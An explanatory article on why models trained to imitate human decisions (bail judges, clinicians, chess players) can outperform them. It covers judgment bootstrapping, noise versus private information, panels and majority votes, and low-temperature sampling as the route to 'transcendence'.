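# Machine learning models trained on human decisions that outperform the humans

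## What it means for a model of human decisions to beat the humans

A machine learning model can learn to predict what a person will decide, such as whether a judge will release a defendant, which move a chess player will make, or how a psychologist will classify a patient. It is trained on the facts of each case and the person's decision, but not on whether that decision turned out to be right. Researchers in several fields have found that such models make better decisions than the people they were built to copy, which is puzzling because a copy would seem able to match the original at best.

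In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on New York City bail records to predict which defendants judges would release, without showing it who later failed to come to court. When they used its predictions to choose whom to jail, fewer defendants failed to appear than under the judges' choices at the same detention rate.

The usual explanation for why a model trained on human decisions can beat the humans is that people are inconsistent. The model learns what their decisions have in common and leaves out the variation from one day, or one judge, to the next. This is plausible, and there is decent evidence for it, but "the model beats the humans" can mean several different things, depending on what the model learned from, which humans it is compared with, and who or what judges the results.

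### Judgment bootstrapping

The finding goes back to psychologists and management researchers of the mid-twentieth century. They gave an expert a set of cases described by numbers, such as test scores, and recorded the expert's judgment on each. They then fitted a linear regression to those judgments, which yields one weight per score, and used the weighted sum in the expert's place. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, derived rules for scheduling production and employment from managers' past decisions. *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (Kunreuther, 1969) summarizes his theory as the claim that a manager decides well on average but may vary a great deal. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried the method on 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients from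 "least" to "most" psychotic. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did. Robyn Dawes found the same with applicants to graduate school, and the method became known as judgment bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of that name.

Goldberg reasoned that a clinician gets bored, tired or ill, and so gives different answers to the same profile on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But the formula is a weighted sum, so it misses any subtle patterns the clinician reads correctly, and only data can show whether that loss outweighs the gain from consistency. Clinical lore held that such patterns were precisely what distinguished psychotic from neurotic patients, so the task was a fairly hard test for the formula. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the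 profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians they modeled in 72% of comparisons.

The gain in accuracy is usually small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. The model was more accurate than the people in 42 of the tasks, and the correlation between judgment and truth improved by .07 on average. The improvement was .12 for novices and only .03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −.07 to .10. On these figures, the case for replacing a novice with a formula is much stronger than for replacing an expert.

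Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people recruited online to guess the average high temperature in various cities for each month of the year. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve guesses for a city. Among people who guessed unaided, the average error was 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit, and replacing the guesses with the curve reduced this by 0.75 degrees. Among people who could consult a forecast for an American city of their choice, the error was 12.7 degrees, and the curve reduced it by 0.63. Both reductions were about 5%. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where people's guesses were worst, and there was no clear gain for American cities. The curve used no temperature data beyond the person's own guesses, but it added the sensible assumption that temperatures change gradually over the year.

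An older study found that formulas could match models of experts without using the experts' weights, which is awkward for the idea that a formula wins because it distils the expert's policy. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported the results for five data sets. For each, he and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor (higher grades count in an applicant's favour, say). On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the experts. On Goldberg's patients, the correlations were .30 for the random formulas and .31 for the models. Weighting every factor equally did better than the models of the experts in all five data sets.

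The human judges still lost to most of the formulas. But the result suggests that in tasks of this sort, the experts' contribution was knowing which facts matter and in which direction, and that any consistent way of adding up those facts would then work. The tasks were simple, with a few numerical factors that each affected the outcome in one direction, so the result does not necessarily apply to chess or medical images.

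Current work differs from this tradition in three ways. The models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, so they can reproduce some of the patterns that Goldberg's formulas had to discard. The datasets are also much larger. Kleinberg and colleagues had records on 758,027 defendants, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used about a billion online chess games. Finally, a single model now usually learns from many people at once, whereas Goldberg built one formula per clinician. This pooling matters because it removes disagreements between people as well as inconsistency within one person, and a study needs extra analysis to separate the two effects.

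### What the model learns from

Every training example has a label, the answer that the model learns to predict. Three kinds of label appear in this literature, and people often confuse them.

One kind of label is the human decision itself, such as a judge releasing a defendant or a player moving a knight. Bowman's rules, Goldberg's formulas, the chess models and the bail model described above all learned from decisions. A model that outperforms the humans is most puzzling in this case, because nothing in the labels corrects the humans' mistakes.

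Another is a consensus label, formed from several experts' readings of the same case by vote, average or discussion. Many diagnostic models learn from such labels. If one of these models beats individual clinicians, part of the gain comes from combining the experts' readings, since the panel would probably have beaten them too. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated .35 with the diagnosis, against .28 for a psychologist working alone. When he fitted a formula to the averaged ratings, the correlation fell slightly, to .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, leaving little for a model to remove.

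The remaining kind of label is a later outcome, such as whether a released defendant came to court. A model trained on outcomes learns from what actually happened, while a model of the expert learns only from the expert's judgments, so it is not surprising if the outcome-trained model beats the expert. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished actuarial models, which are fitted to the thing being predicted, from bootstrapping models, which are fitted to the judge's predictions of it. Later authors have been less careful. Kaufmann and Wittmann introduce bootstrapping as something that the psychologist Paul Meehl demonstrated in 1954, but on Dawes's account the formulas Meehl compared with clinicians were fitted to outcomes. Kaufmann and Wittmann's own calculations do use models of the judges. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues trained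 both kinds of model on the same records, and the large reductions in crime and jailing for which people cite the paper come from the outcome-trained one.

Where correct answers are available, training on them usually produces a more accurate model than training on human decisions. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of how people and models classify images, compared models trained on human choices with models trained on the correct categories in 36 configurations. The models trained on human choices predicted people's choices better in all 36. The models trained on correct categories were more accurate in 22, those trained on human choices were more accurate in two, and the other 12 had no clear winner. So a model can predict people's choices well without being the most accurate model that could have been built. Models of experts are mostly of interest in fields where the correct answer arrives late,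 is expensive to obtain, or is never known.

### Noise, bias and private information

Noise is variation in decisions on cases that deserve the same decision. For example, a teacher might give an essay a B on Monday but a C on Friday, and a colleague might give it an A. Noise limits how accurately anyone can predict people's decisions. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces a model for predicting human chess moves, reports that accuracy for weak players levels off at around 50%. Their play is simple enough to model but too erratic to predict more accurately.

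Statistical bias is error in the same direction across similar cases. If a commuter always allows twenty minutes for a thirty-minute drive, the average of a month of those estimates is still twenty minutes, and a model trained on them will repeat the error. A model may partly avoid the bias if the decisions are also inconsistent. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent decisions act as accidental experiments from which an algorithm can learn that the usual decision was wrong. In his analysis, if the decisions are not noisy enough, the algorithm will preserve the bias or make it worse.

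Private information is anything the human knew that is missing from the recorded data. For example, a mechanic hears a grinding noise and replaces a bearing that had years left in it, judging by the service log. A model trained on service logs would not have replaced the bearing.

Any human decision has a part that the recorded facts predict and a part that they don't. The model keeps the predictable part, including any bias, and drops the rest, which is a mixture of noise and the person's private information. The model outperforms the person when removing the noise helps more than losing the private information hurts.

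Economists commonly assume, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, that a judge who departs from what the file would predict has seen something useful. Their result counts against that assumption on the whole, but judges may still sometimes see something useful, because a comparison of this kind measures only the net effect. It also doesn't identify what makes the departures harmful. The cause might be the judge's mood, or the judge might give too much weight to a defendant's appearance in the courtroom. If the records don't include appearance, a model can't learn to react to it, so the model leaves out the judge's reaction along with every other influence missing from the records.

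### Which humans, and who keeps score

A model's demonstrators are the people whose behaviour it learns from. The model beats the average demonstrator if its score is higher than the mean of their scores, which can be easy if a few of them are very bad. It beats a typical demonstrator if its score is higher than their median. Beating the best demonstrator is much harder. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "transcendence" for this case, in which the model's average reward on the test cases exceeds that of every demonstrator.

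Goldberg's study contains all of these comparisons, and the answer changes from one to the next.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | .33 |
| Models of individual clinicians, mean | .31 |
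| Middle-ranked clinician | .30 |
| Individual clinicians, mean | .28 |

The typical model of a clinician, at .31, does better than the average clinician and slightly better than the median one, but worse than the best clinician and the panel. One model beat every clinician, but Goldberg needed the diagnoses to identify it and found no reliable way to do so without them. The method is meant for cases where the truth is unknown, and in those cases averaging the clinicians' ratings would have worked better, if every clinician could rate every case.

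When a model learns from only one person, that person is the average, the typical and the best demonstrator, so beating any of these means the same thing. A model trained on many people can beat the best of them without correcting anyone's mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that such a model imitates a group, not a person. If it answers legal questions the way lawyers do and cryptography questions the way cryptographers do, it will outscore every lawyer and every cryptographer on a test that covers both. This advantage is real, but it comes from combining different people's knowledge and has little to do with removing noise from their decisions.

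Judging whether a model beats humans requires a standard for good decisions, and studies use three. Real outcomes are the most convincing, but they are often incomplete because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Game results are clearer because a win does not depend on anyone's opinion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could rate their chess models by playing them against a standard chess program. The third standard is the judgment of a panel of experts, which studies treat as the truth when nothing better is available.

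The choice of standard for judging accuracy may affect the size of the gain. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average improvement of .08 when the standard was objective and .03 when it was another person's judgment, although only four tasks used the latter. Even Goldberg's standard was partly human, since the diagnoses he treated as correct for his 861 patients came from other clinicians, who had more information. A panel of experts can also make mistakes, and a model trained on similar experts may get credit for repeating those mistakes.

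## How averaging removes inconsistency

Suppose a removals firm sends an estimator to each customer's home to predict how many hours the move will take. The firm records the number of rooms, the floor and the distance to the new address. The estimator also notices things that nobody records, such as a narrow staircase or a piano. The firm could train a model on its records and the estimator's past predictions, then stop paying for visits. Whether the firm's predictions would improve depends on how erratic the estimator is and how much the estimator learns from a visit that isn't in the records.

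### When the model beats the expert

Call the recorded facts x and the time the move takes y. Then

y = f(x) + z

Here f(x) is the average time for homes with the same recorded facts, and z is the adjustment, up or down, for what the estimator sees on the visit, so z averages zero for any given x. If big homes often contain pianos, f(x) includes the usual delay for pianos in big homes, and a model can learn this delay even though nobody records the pianos.

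The estimator's prediction is

f(x) + z + b + e

where b is a constant bias and e is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with the home. This is a generous picture of the estimator, who understands the recorded facts and makes full use of the visit. The error is b + e, and its average square is b² + Var(e), where the variance Var(e) is the average squared size of the noise.

With unlimited data, a model of this expert learns the expert's average prediction for each x. Both z and e average out, so the model predicts f(x) + b. Its error is b − z, which gives a mean squared error of b² + Var(z). The bias adds b² to the mean squared error of both the expert and the model, so the model is more accurate exactly when Var(e) is larger than Var(z), that is, when the noise is larger than the value of the private information.

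Suppose the estimator predicts two hours too many on average, so b = 2, and what the estimator sees on a visit typically changes the time by three hours, so Var(z) = 9. If the noise is typically six hours, its variance is 36. The estimator's mean squared error is then 4 + 36 = 40 and the model's is 4 + 9 = 13, which correspond to typical errors of 6.3 and 3.6 hours. But if the noise is typically only two hours, the estimator's mean squared error falls to 4 + 4 = 8 while the model's stays at 13, and the firm should keep sending the estimator. Bad luck on the day, such as a traffic jam, would add the same amount to both mean squared errors.

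The condition is about averages, so a model can meet it and still be badly wrong on a rare job. If one home in a hundred contains something that adds thirty hours to the job, that alone makes Var(z) about 9. The model would still, on average, beat the estimator with a noise variance of 36, but it would be wrong by more than a day on that one job. The estimator would easily have seen the problem when visiting the home.

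The firm could also combine the two, starting from the model's prediction and moving part of the way towards the estimator's. The best fraction to move is Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(e)). When the noise variance is 36, this is 20%, and the mean squared error is 11.2, better than either alone. When the noise variance is 4, the best fraction is about 70% and the error is 6.8, again better than either. But to choose the fraction, the firm has to know roughly how large the two variances are.

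The firm can learn something about z and e without knowing how long any move took. The model fails to predict z + e, so it is more accurate than the estimator if more than half of the variation in z + e is noise. To measure the noise, the firm could have the estimator assess some homes twice, far enough apart to forget the first visit. Any difference between the two predictions is noise, and the rest of the unpredicted variation is the estimator's response to what is in the home. The firm would need the actual times to tell whether that response was right.

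Goldberg cites a decade of research in which linear formulas' predictions correlated with clinicians' judgments about as highly as the clinicians' repeated judgments of the same cases correlated with each other (their reliability). If both correlations are .8, noise makes up 20% of the variation in the judgments and the formula leaves 36% unexplained (one minus .8 squared), so noise is a little over half of the unexplained variation. But the clinicians in such studies usually worked from a fixed set of numbers that the formula also had, so the studies are a poor guide to jobs where the expert gets information the formula lacks by meeting the patient or walking through the house.

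### Learning from a single expert

A model can average away one person's noise even when that person judges each case only once, because it averages over similar cases. If the estimator has visited 25 homes with nearly the same recorded facts, the average of those 25 predictions has only a twenty-fifth of the noise variance of a single prediction. The same is true of the variance from private information, because one home's wide hallway offsets another's piano.

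The remaining error comes from limited training data. With a noise variance of 36, the two sources together have a variance of 45, and dividing by 25 leaves 1.8. This raises the model's mean squared error from the ideal 13 to 14.8, still far below the estimator's 40.

A regression also averages out noise, though less visibly. When it fits k weights to n cases, it behaves roughly as if each prediction were an average over n/k cases, so the extra error is about k(Var(z) + Var(e))/n. The noise that gives the model its advantage therefore also increases the number of cases it needs for training. If the noise variance is 12, the estimator's error is 16 and the ideal model's is 13. A regression with ten weights, trained on 50 homes, has an extra error of about 4.2, for a total of 17.2, which is worse than the estimator's. Training it on 100 homes reduces the extra error to about 2.1 and the total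 to 15.1, which is better than the estimator's.

The advantage shrank in this way in Goldberg's data. For the 200 patients from the site where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 formulas beat the clinicians they modeled when he fitted them to every case. When he fitted them to about 33 patients and tested them on the rest, they beat the clinicians in 62% of the comparisons. Thirty-three patients are very few for estimating the eleven weights in each formula. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regressions fitted to outcomes need some 15 to 20 cases per factor before their weights do better on new cases than equal weights.

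A weighted sum is consistent, but it loses any skill that depends on combinations of recorded facts, such as knowing that a large flat on a high floor takes far longer than its size and floor would each suggest. The gain in consistency can still outweigh this loss. In an experiment that Dawes describes, people judged the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness. The experimenters had computed the true values by multiplying these features in pairs, so a weighted sum was the wrong kind of formula. Even so, weighted sums fitted to people's judgments correlated .89 with the true values on average, against .84 for the judgments themselves. People had no information that the model lacked, so a flexible enough model with enough data would have outperformed them if their judgments contained any noise at all.

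Averaging over cases also requires the noise to differ from one case to the next. If the estimator is pessimistic all winter and most of the training data come from winter, the model learns that pessimism as bias. Future cases have to resemble past ones too. If the firm buys a bigger van, the estimator can allow for it the next morning, but the model will keep predicting times for the old van until someone retrains it.

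### Experts who misuse what they see

So far the estimator has given private information the right weight. Suppose instead the estimator notices the piano but allows twice as much extra time as it needs. The prediction is now f(x) + 2z + b + e, and the error is z + b + e. With the noise variance still 4, the mean squared error rises from 8 to 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, so the estimator is now less accurate than the model. The model's error is still 13, because the overreactions average out along with everything else about individual homes.

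In general, if the estimator multiplies z by a weight w, the model wins when

Var(e) + (w − 1)²Var(z) > Var(z)

If w is 0, the estimator ignores what is in the home. If w is 0 or 2, the model beats the estimator whenever the estimates contain any noise. If w is above 2, the model beats even a perfectly consistent estimator.

An expert who loses to the model may therefore be consistent in the everyday sense, reacting to the same overrated detail in the same way every time. In their study of bail judges, Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that people give too much weight to vivid details such as eye contact and too little to duller facts such as past behaviour. If a detail is unrecorded, the model drops the expert's whole reaction to it only when the detail is unrelated to anything in the records, and otherwise keeps part of the reaction.

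### The trade-off in judgment studies

Psychologists had a version of this calculation by 1964, written in correlations instead of squared errors. They call it the lens model equation:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judge's answers and a linear formula fitted to them, which serves as the model of the judge. Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for predicting it, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the judge departs from the model in the right cases, because of private information or a pattern that a weighted sum can't represent. The model's accuracy is G·Rₑ. Replacing the judge with the model raises Rₛ to 1 and removes any contribution from C.

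For the average clinician in Goldberg's study, G was .68 and Rₑ was .46, which gives the model its accuracy of .31. The clinician's consistency was .77 rather than 1, which lowered the clinician's accuracy by about .07. Departures from the formula raised it by about .045. The model's advantage of .03 was the difference between these two amounts, so a modest change in either could have reversed the result.

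*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgment tasks. The judges' average accuracy was .55 and that of their models was .64, although the models weren't tested on new cases, so this comparison probably overstates their accuracy. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had to find or work out the relevant facts themselves than when the researchers gave them a list. C averaged .13 in the first kind of task and .03 in the second, which Karelaia and Hogarth take as a sign that the judges used information the researchers had not put in their models. The advantage was also smaller for experienced judges. Both findings fit the condition, since judges who gather their own facts have more private information that a model would leave out, and experienced judges probably use such information better.

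In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that models of judges would improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people could apply the method blindly where the truth is unknown. That seems too confident. Kaufmann and Wittmann list several exceptions, including a study in which clinicians estimated IQ from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests. The models' correlations with the true scores were lower than the clinicians' by .14 in one comparison and .17 in another. This may be partly because the formulas were poorly estimated from only 30 profiles with ten scores each, but someone applying the method blindly would face the same problem.

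### Why a panel keeps what a model loses

The firm could also reduce noise by sending several estimators to the same home and averaging their predictions. Each estimator predicts f(x) + z + b + e, where e is noise. If the noise is independent across estimators, the average of m predictions has a mean squared error of b² + Var(e)/m. The average keeps the private information z, because all the estimators saw the same piano. A model loses z along with e, because it averages over different homes, where the private information differs.

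With a noise variance of 36, four estimators have an error of 4 + 9 = 13, the same as the ideal model of one estimator, and nine have an error of 4 + 4 = 8. In general, an ideal model of one expert is as accurate as a panel of Var(e)/Var(z) people. A larger panel is more accurate, but the model costs almost nothing to consult and can be the only practical choice when there are thousands of cases.

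The calculation assumes that every panel member sees everything. Suppose instead that each of nine estimators inspects a different part of the home, finds an equal and independent share of the private information, and assumes the rest is normal. When the firm averages their predictions, it counts each discovery at a ninth of its value, because the other eight estimators didn't know about it. The average loses most of the private information, and with a noise variance of 36 the panel does worse than the model.

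| Who makes the prediction | Error if noise variance is 36 | Error if noise variance is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimator who sees the whole home | 40 | 8 |
| Ideal model of that estimator | 13 | 13 |
| Nine estimators who each see the whole home | 8 | 4.4 |
| Nine estimators who each see a different ninth | 15.1 | 11.6 |

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model to separate bias, noise and information in forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which forecasters bet against one another, also reduced bias and made use of information scattered among the forecasters. Averaging treats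 every disagreement as noise, so it is a poor choice when people disagree because they know different things. Still, noise seems to account for much of the error in individual forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise*, an earlier paper that introduced the method, found that training, teamwork and picking out talented forecasters all helped partly by reducing noise.

The lens model equation also shows why the formula fitted to the average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists was slightly less accurate than the average itself. The panel's consistency was .89, against .77 for a typical member, so inconsistency lowered its accuracy by only about .036. Its departures from the formula raised its accuracy by about .052, slightly more than a typical member's did. The formula removed both effects, and the second was larger. The departures can't have reflected private information, since everyone had the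 same test scores. They were presumably patterns that several clinicians read correctly and that became clearer once averaging cancelled their individual noise.

### Majority votes

Many decisions are a choice between two answers, such as whether to release a defendant. For these, a majority vote can take the place of an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the basic result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

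A majority vote is more reliable than a single judge when the judges are usually right. If eleven judges are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k are right is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven, multiplied by 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k). Adding this up for k from six to eleven gives about 92%. Voting reduces accuracy when the judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 25%.

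A model trained on one judge's decisions can use a similar majority vote across that judge's past cases. If the judge was right in 70% of the cases with a particular set of recorded facts, a model that always gives the judge's more common answer, rather than choosing at random in proportion to the votes, will be right every time. This assumes that all cases with those recorded facts have the same right answer. If private information would change the answer in some of them, the model gets those cases wrong.

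Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Secret ballots stop judges from influencing one another, but their votes are still related if they read the same file or heard the same lying witness. Suppose that in three quarters of cases the evidence is clear and each judge is right 80% of the time, while in the remaining quarter it is misleading and each is right 40% of the time. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of eleven is right in only about 80% of cases, compared with 92% if their votes were independent. Adding more judges lowers the figure towards 75%, because a very large group gets almost every misleading case wrong.

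## Why the model must pick its most likely answer

Numerical estimates can be averaged, but choices such as chess moves cannot. A model trained on people's choices instead learns a probability for each option. If 40% of players castle in a certain position, the model gives castling a probability of about 0.4. It could then pick moves at random according to these probabilities, castling 40% of the time, or always play the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues proved that which method the model uses can determine whether it outperforms the people it learned from.

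### The formal definition

Suppose there are k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each training example pairs an input with the answer of one expert, picked at random, so the answers in the training data follow the average of the experts' probabilities, which is called the mixture:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If one player castles with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.1, an equal mixture of their moves gives castling a probability of 0.4. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the answers in the data, and the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the mixture's. With unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern, the model reproduces the mixture exactly.

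A reward r(x, y) measures how good the answer y is for the input x. It might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the chance of winning after a chess move. R(f) is the average reward over the test inputs when f supplies the answers. Transcendence, or beating the best demonstrator, means that

R(model) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

These are overall averages, so the model can still lose to any of the experts on particular inputs.

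### A perfect copy earns the average

In this setting, an exact copy of the mixture never achieves transcendence. Drawing an answer from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer, so the copy's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. If three experts are right 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, the copy is right 50% of the time. A model that copies a single expert does only as well as that expert.

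The proof relies on every expert being equally likely to have answered any given input. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If they contribute equally to the training data on both subjects, a model that copies their answers also scores 60%. But if each contributes 80% of the data on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, more than either expert.

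For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy can beat both only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

over the test inputs is positive. Here rₐ and r_b are the experts' expected rewards on an input, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the training data on it. In other words, the experts must tend to answer more of the questions on which they are the better of the two. This is necessary but not sufficient, because if the tendency is weak and one expert is much better overall, the copy will still lose to that expert.

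### Lowering the temperature

Where the experts do contribute equally, the model has to depart from the probabilities it learned. The usual way is to lower the temperature T. The standard formula, which appears in Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and six other moves 0.1 each. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, so the best move's share becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. At 0.25, the formula raises them to the fourth power, and the share becomes about 98%. Lowering the temperature makes the model play the best move more often without changing what it has learned about chess.

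This helps only if the favourite is a good move. The table compares that position with one in which a popular mistake has a probability of 0.4, the best move has 0.3, and three other moves have 0.1 each.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move when it is the favourite | Chance of the best move when a mistake is the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 32% |
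| 0.25 | 98% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most likely answer. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely answer, or is split equally among tied answers, so the model's reward approaches the reward for always giving the most likely answer. If that reward is higher than the best expert's, the model's reward is also higher once the temperature is close enough to zero. The converse holds because the model always gives its most likely answer at temperature zero. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the standard one but has the same limit.

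The result doesn't cover intermediate temperatures. If the second position in the table came from a model of a single player, the model would be right 32% of the time at temperature 0.5, slightly more than the player's 30%, even though always playing its most likely move would never be right. Lowering the temperature a little mostly removes the rare mistakes, but lowering it further also removes the best move.

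### Experts that a model can surpass

The remaining two results describe experts for whom the most likely answer is always right. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random from all the options. The best answer gets all of the expert's deliberate choices plus an equal share of the random ones, so it is always the most likely. In the first position in the table, for example, a player who chooses at random among the seven moves 70% of the time will play the best one 40% of the time, 30% on purpose and 10% by luck. A model of this player at a temperature near zero would play it every time. The proof holds unless the expert always guesses.

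The other result concerns specialists who are each perfect on one kind of input and guess at random on the rest. Suppose there are five specialists, five equally common kinds of question and ten possible answers. Each specialist is right on a fifth of the questions and a tenth of the others, or 28% overall. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and four guess, so the mixture assigns a probability of 0.28 to the right answer and 0.08 to each wrong one. The most likely answer is therefore always right. The test has to include at least two kinds of question, because otherwise one specialist would already be perfect on it.

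Real experts don't make uniformly random mistakes, but the argument can hold without that assumption. If two experts are each right 45% of the time on a question, and each has one favourite mistake that accounts for the other 55%, a model of either expert alone would always make that expert's mistake at a temperature near zero. But if the two mistakes differ, a model of both experts would give the right answer a probability of 0.45 and each mistake 0.275, so it would always choose the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half.

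### How much data the vote needs

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's jury theorem to votes among more than two options. Their version requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the right option than any one wrong option, so voters can be right much less than half the time.

But the crowd may have to be very large if the right option has only a small lead. List and Goodin calculated that if each voter picks the right option with probability 0.4 and two others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the right one wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 97% with 1,001. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it wins 94% of the time with only 51 voters. A model faces a similar problem if it has seen few comparable cases, because the most common answer in its data may not be the one its experts would give most often.

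Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming unlimited data and test inputs that could all have appeared in training. Neither assumption holds in chess, where most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Even so, two of their three chess models beat the best players they had learned from, but only at low temperatures.

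Long tasks can require far more data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries to match an expert's error-free performance using only recordings in which the expert makes random errors. In the worst case, the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an expert has a 20% chance of going wrong at each of 31 steps, only about one recording in a thousand is free of errors.

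Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small language models to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The expert was another model, altered to have a 20% chance of error at each step and to produce nonsense after its first error. Models that learned from recordings of the expert's work failed completely, even with more than a million recordings. Other models worked through the problems themselves, always taking their most likely next step, and learned what the expert would have done at each point. These models became perfectly accurate. Taking the most likely step let them avoid most errors and so reach late steps at which the expert's advice was still useful. Two existing methods, in which the model chose its steps at random from its own probabilities, failed. Most records of human decisions are fixed recordings, so this remedy is available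 only if someone can ask the expert new questions.

The most likely answer is also harder to identify when the answer is a sequence. A language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and the temperature applies to each piece separately. Suppose 40% of students start a problem with algebra and all write the same solution, while 60% start with a diagram and then split evenly between two other solutions. A model of these students at a temperature near zero would start with a diagram, the more common first step, and end up with a solution that only 30% of students wrote. Karan and Du developed a method that favours whole answers that are likely. Reinforcement learning trains a model further, based on whether its answers are correct. Karan and Du's method needs no further training, but it came close to the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and did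 better on a set of programming problems.

### When the most popular answer is wrong

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. A model trained on their answers would sometimes answer correctly at temperature 1 but never at a temperature near zero.

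In one study, art professionals judged the prices of twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, while the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. A model that copied these professionals exactly would be right about 30% of the time on such works at temperature 1, but only about 10% of the time at a temperature near zero.

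As a partial remedy, Prelec and colleagues asked people to predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions, this method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. But ordinary records of decisions contain no such predictions, so a model trained on those records can't use the method.

Whether the most likely answer is right depends on how common the expert's errors are and how concentrated they are. When the errors are of an unknown kind, Sriraman and colleagues guarantee that the right answer stays the most likely by requiring that η(1 + ρ) be less than 1, where η is how often noise replaces the expert's choice and ρ is the largest share of that noise that any one answer can receive. If noise replaces 60% of choices, the condition holds as long as no single mistake makes up two thirds or more of the noise. Without some such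 assumption, it may be impossible to tell from the data what the expert would have done without errors, because a common mistake looks exactly like a preference.

Most tests contain some questions where the voters' most likely answer is right and others where it is wrong. Adding votes can then raise accuracy at first and later lower it, as with the judges who sometimes read misleading evidence. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) traces this pattern to tests with a large share of hard questions. A large vote can do worse than a single voter. Suppose voters choosing between two answers are right 80% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, and 70% of the questions are hard. A single voter scores 55.5% and a majority of five scores about 57%, but the majority of a very large group scores only about 30%.

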